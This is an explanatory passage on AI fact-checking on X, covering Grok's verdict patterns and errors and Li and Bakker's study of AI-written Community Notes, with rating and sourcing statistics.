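Grok may have searched the web for many of the answers in the last two rows, but readers could not see what it found. So about 70% of the replies gave readers less than the retrieved passages, which Guo and colleagues already consider a weak justification. The replies in the first row named sources, but the study did not test whether those sources supported the verdicts.

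Of the 19,042 posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. By contrast, Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts published by 39 professional fact-checking organisations were favourable. AVeriTeC's claims come from professional fact-checks, so a system that leans towards "refuted" could do well on them and then wrongly reject many of the true posts that people ask about. However, the 51.4% depends on Grok's own judgement. Perplexity's search model judged a sample of the same posts and, where it could reach a conclusion, agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But both systems search the same web, so they can make the same mistake.

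Images are particularly difficult to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers in the first days of the war in June 2025. Its examples of incorrect fact-checking include an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport with more than 6.8 million views. The fact-checkers whom Greta Warren and her colleagues interviewed wanted tools to identify the exact frames or seconds that look manipulated so that they could show them to readers, and a list of web pages does not identify these.

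### Community Notes written by AI

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters whose ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. In the sample from early 2026, only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, while Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post, so a reader who doubts a true post has to look elsewhere for confirmation.

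X now allows AI systems to write notes and labels them as such. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system of this kind and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It works in four steps:

1. X supplies a post that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading.
2. Grok 4 Fast searches the web and X for evidence.
3. GPT-5 mini decides whether to write a note. It rejected 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead and 6.9% for lack of evidence.
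4. GPT-5 mini writes the note, and a program checks its length, its links and whether it sounds opinionated.

The system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially those on the right.

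X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, even though the AI notes were rated better. The AI system had to wait until users flagged a post, so its notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference was not statistically significant.

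Raters could also choose tags to explain their ratings. The first row below covers ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the others cover "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes cited established news organisations more often than the human notes did. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of the AI notes and 1.6% of the human notes, while 4.2% of the AI notes and 18.7% of the human notes linked to posts on X. An independent rating service gave somewhat better credibility ratings to the sites in the AI notes, but it covered only 57.9% of the AI notes' links and 38.4% of the human notes' links.

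The program checked that the links worked, and the site ratings describe whole publishers, so even a note with better sources may link to pages that do not support it. Raters could open the linked pages, but the study does not report how many did. Raters also tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes, so the AI notes' advantage may lie more in sourcing and neutral wording than in accuracy. The share of "not needed" tags was high, often because the system treated jokes or opinions as factual claims, and in those cases the evidence could be correct without justifying a note.

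Li and Bakker kept the search separate from the writing so that they could inspect how the system collected and used evidence. Readers of a note on X see only its text and, on average, one or two links. They can learn even less about most other AI notes, because outsiders can observe little of how those systems work. According to a May 2026 headline that Li and Bakker cite, eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes.
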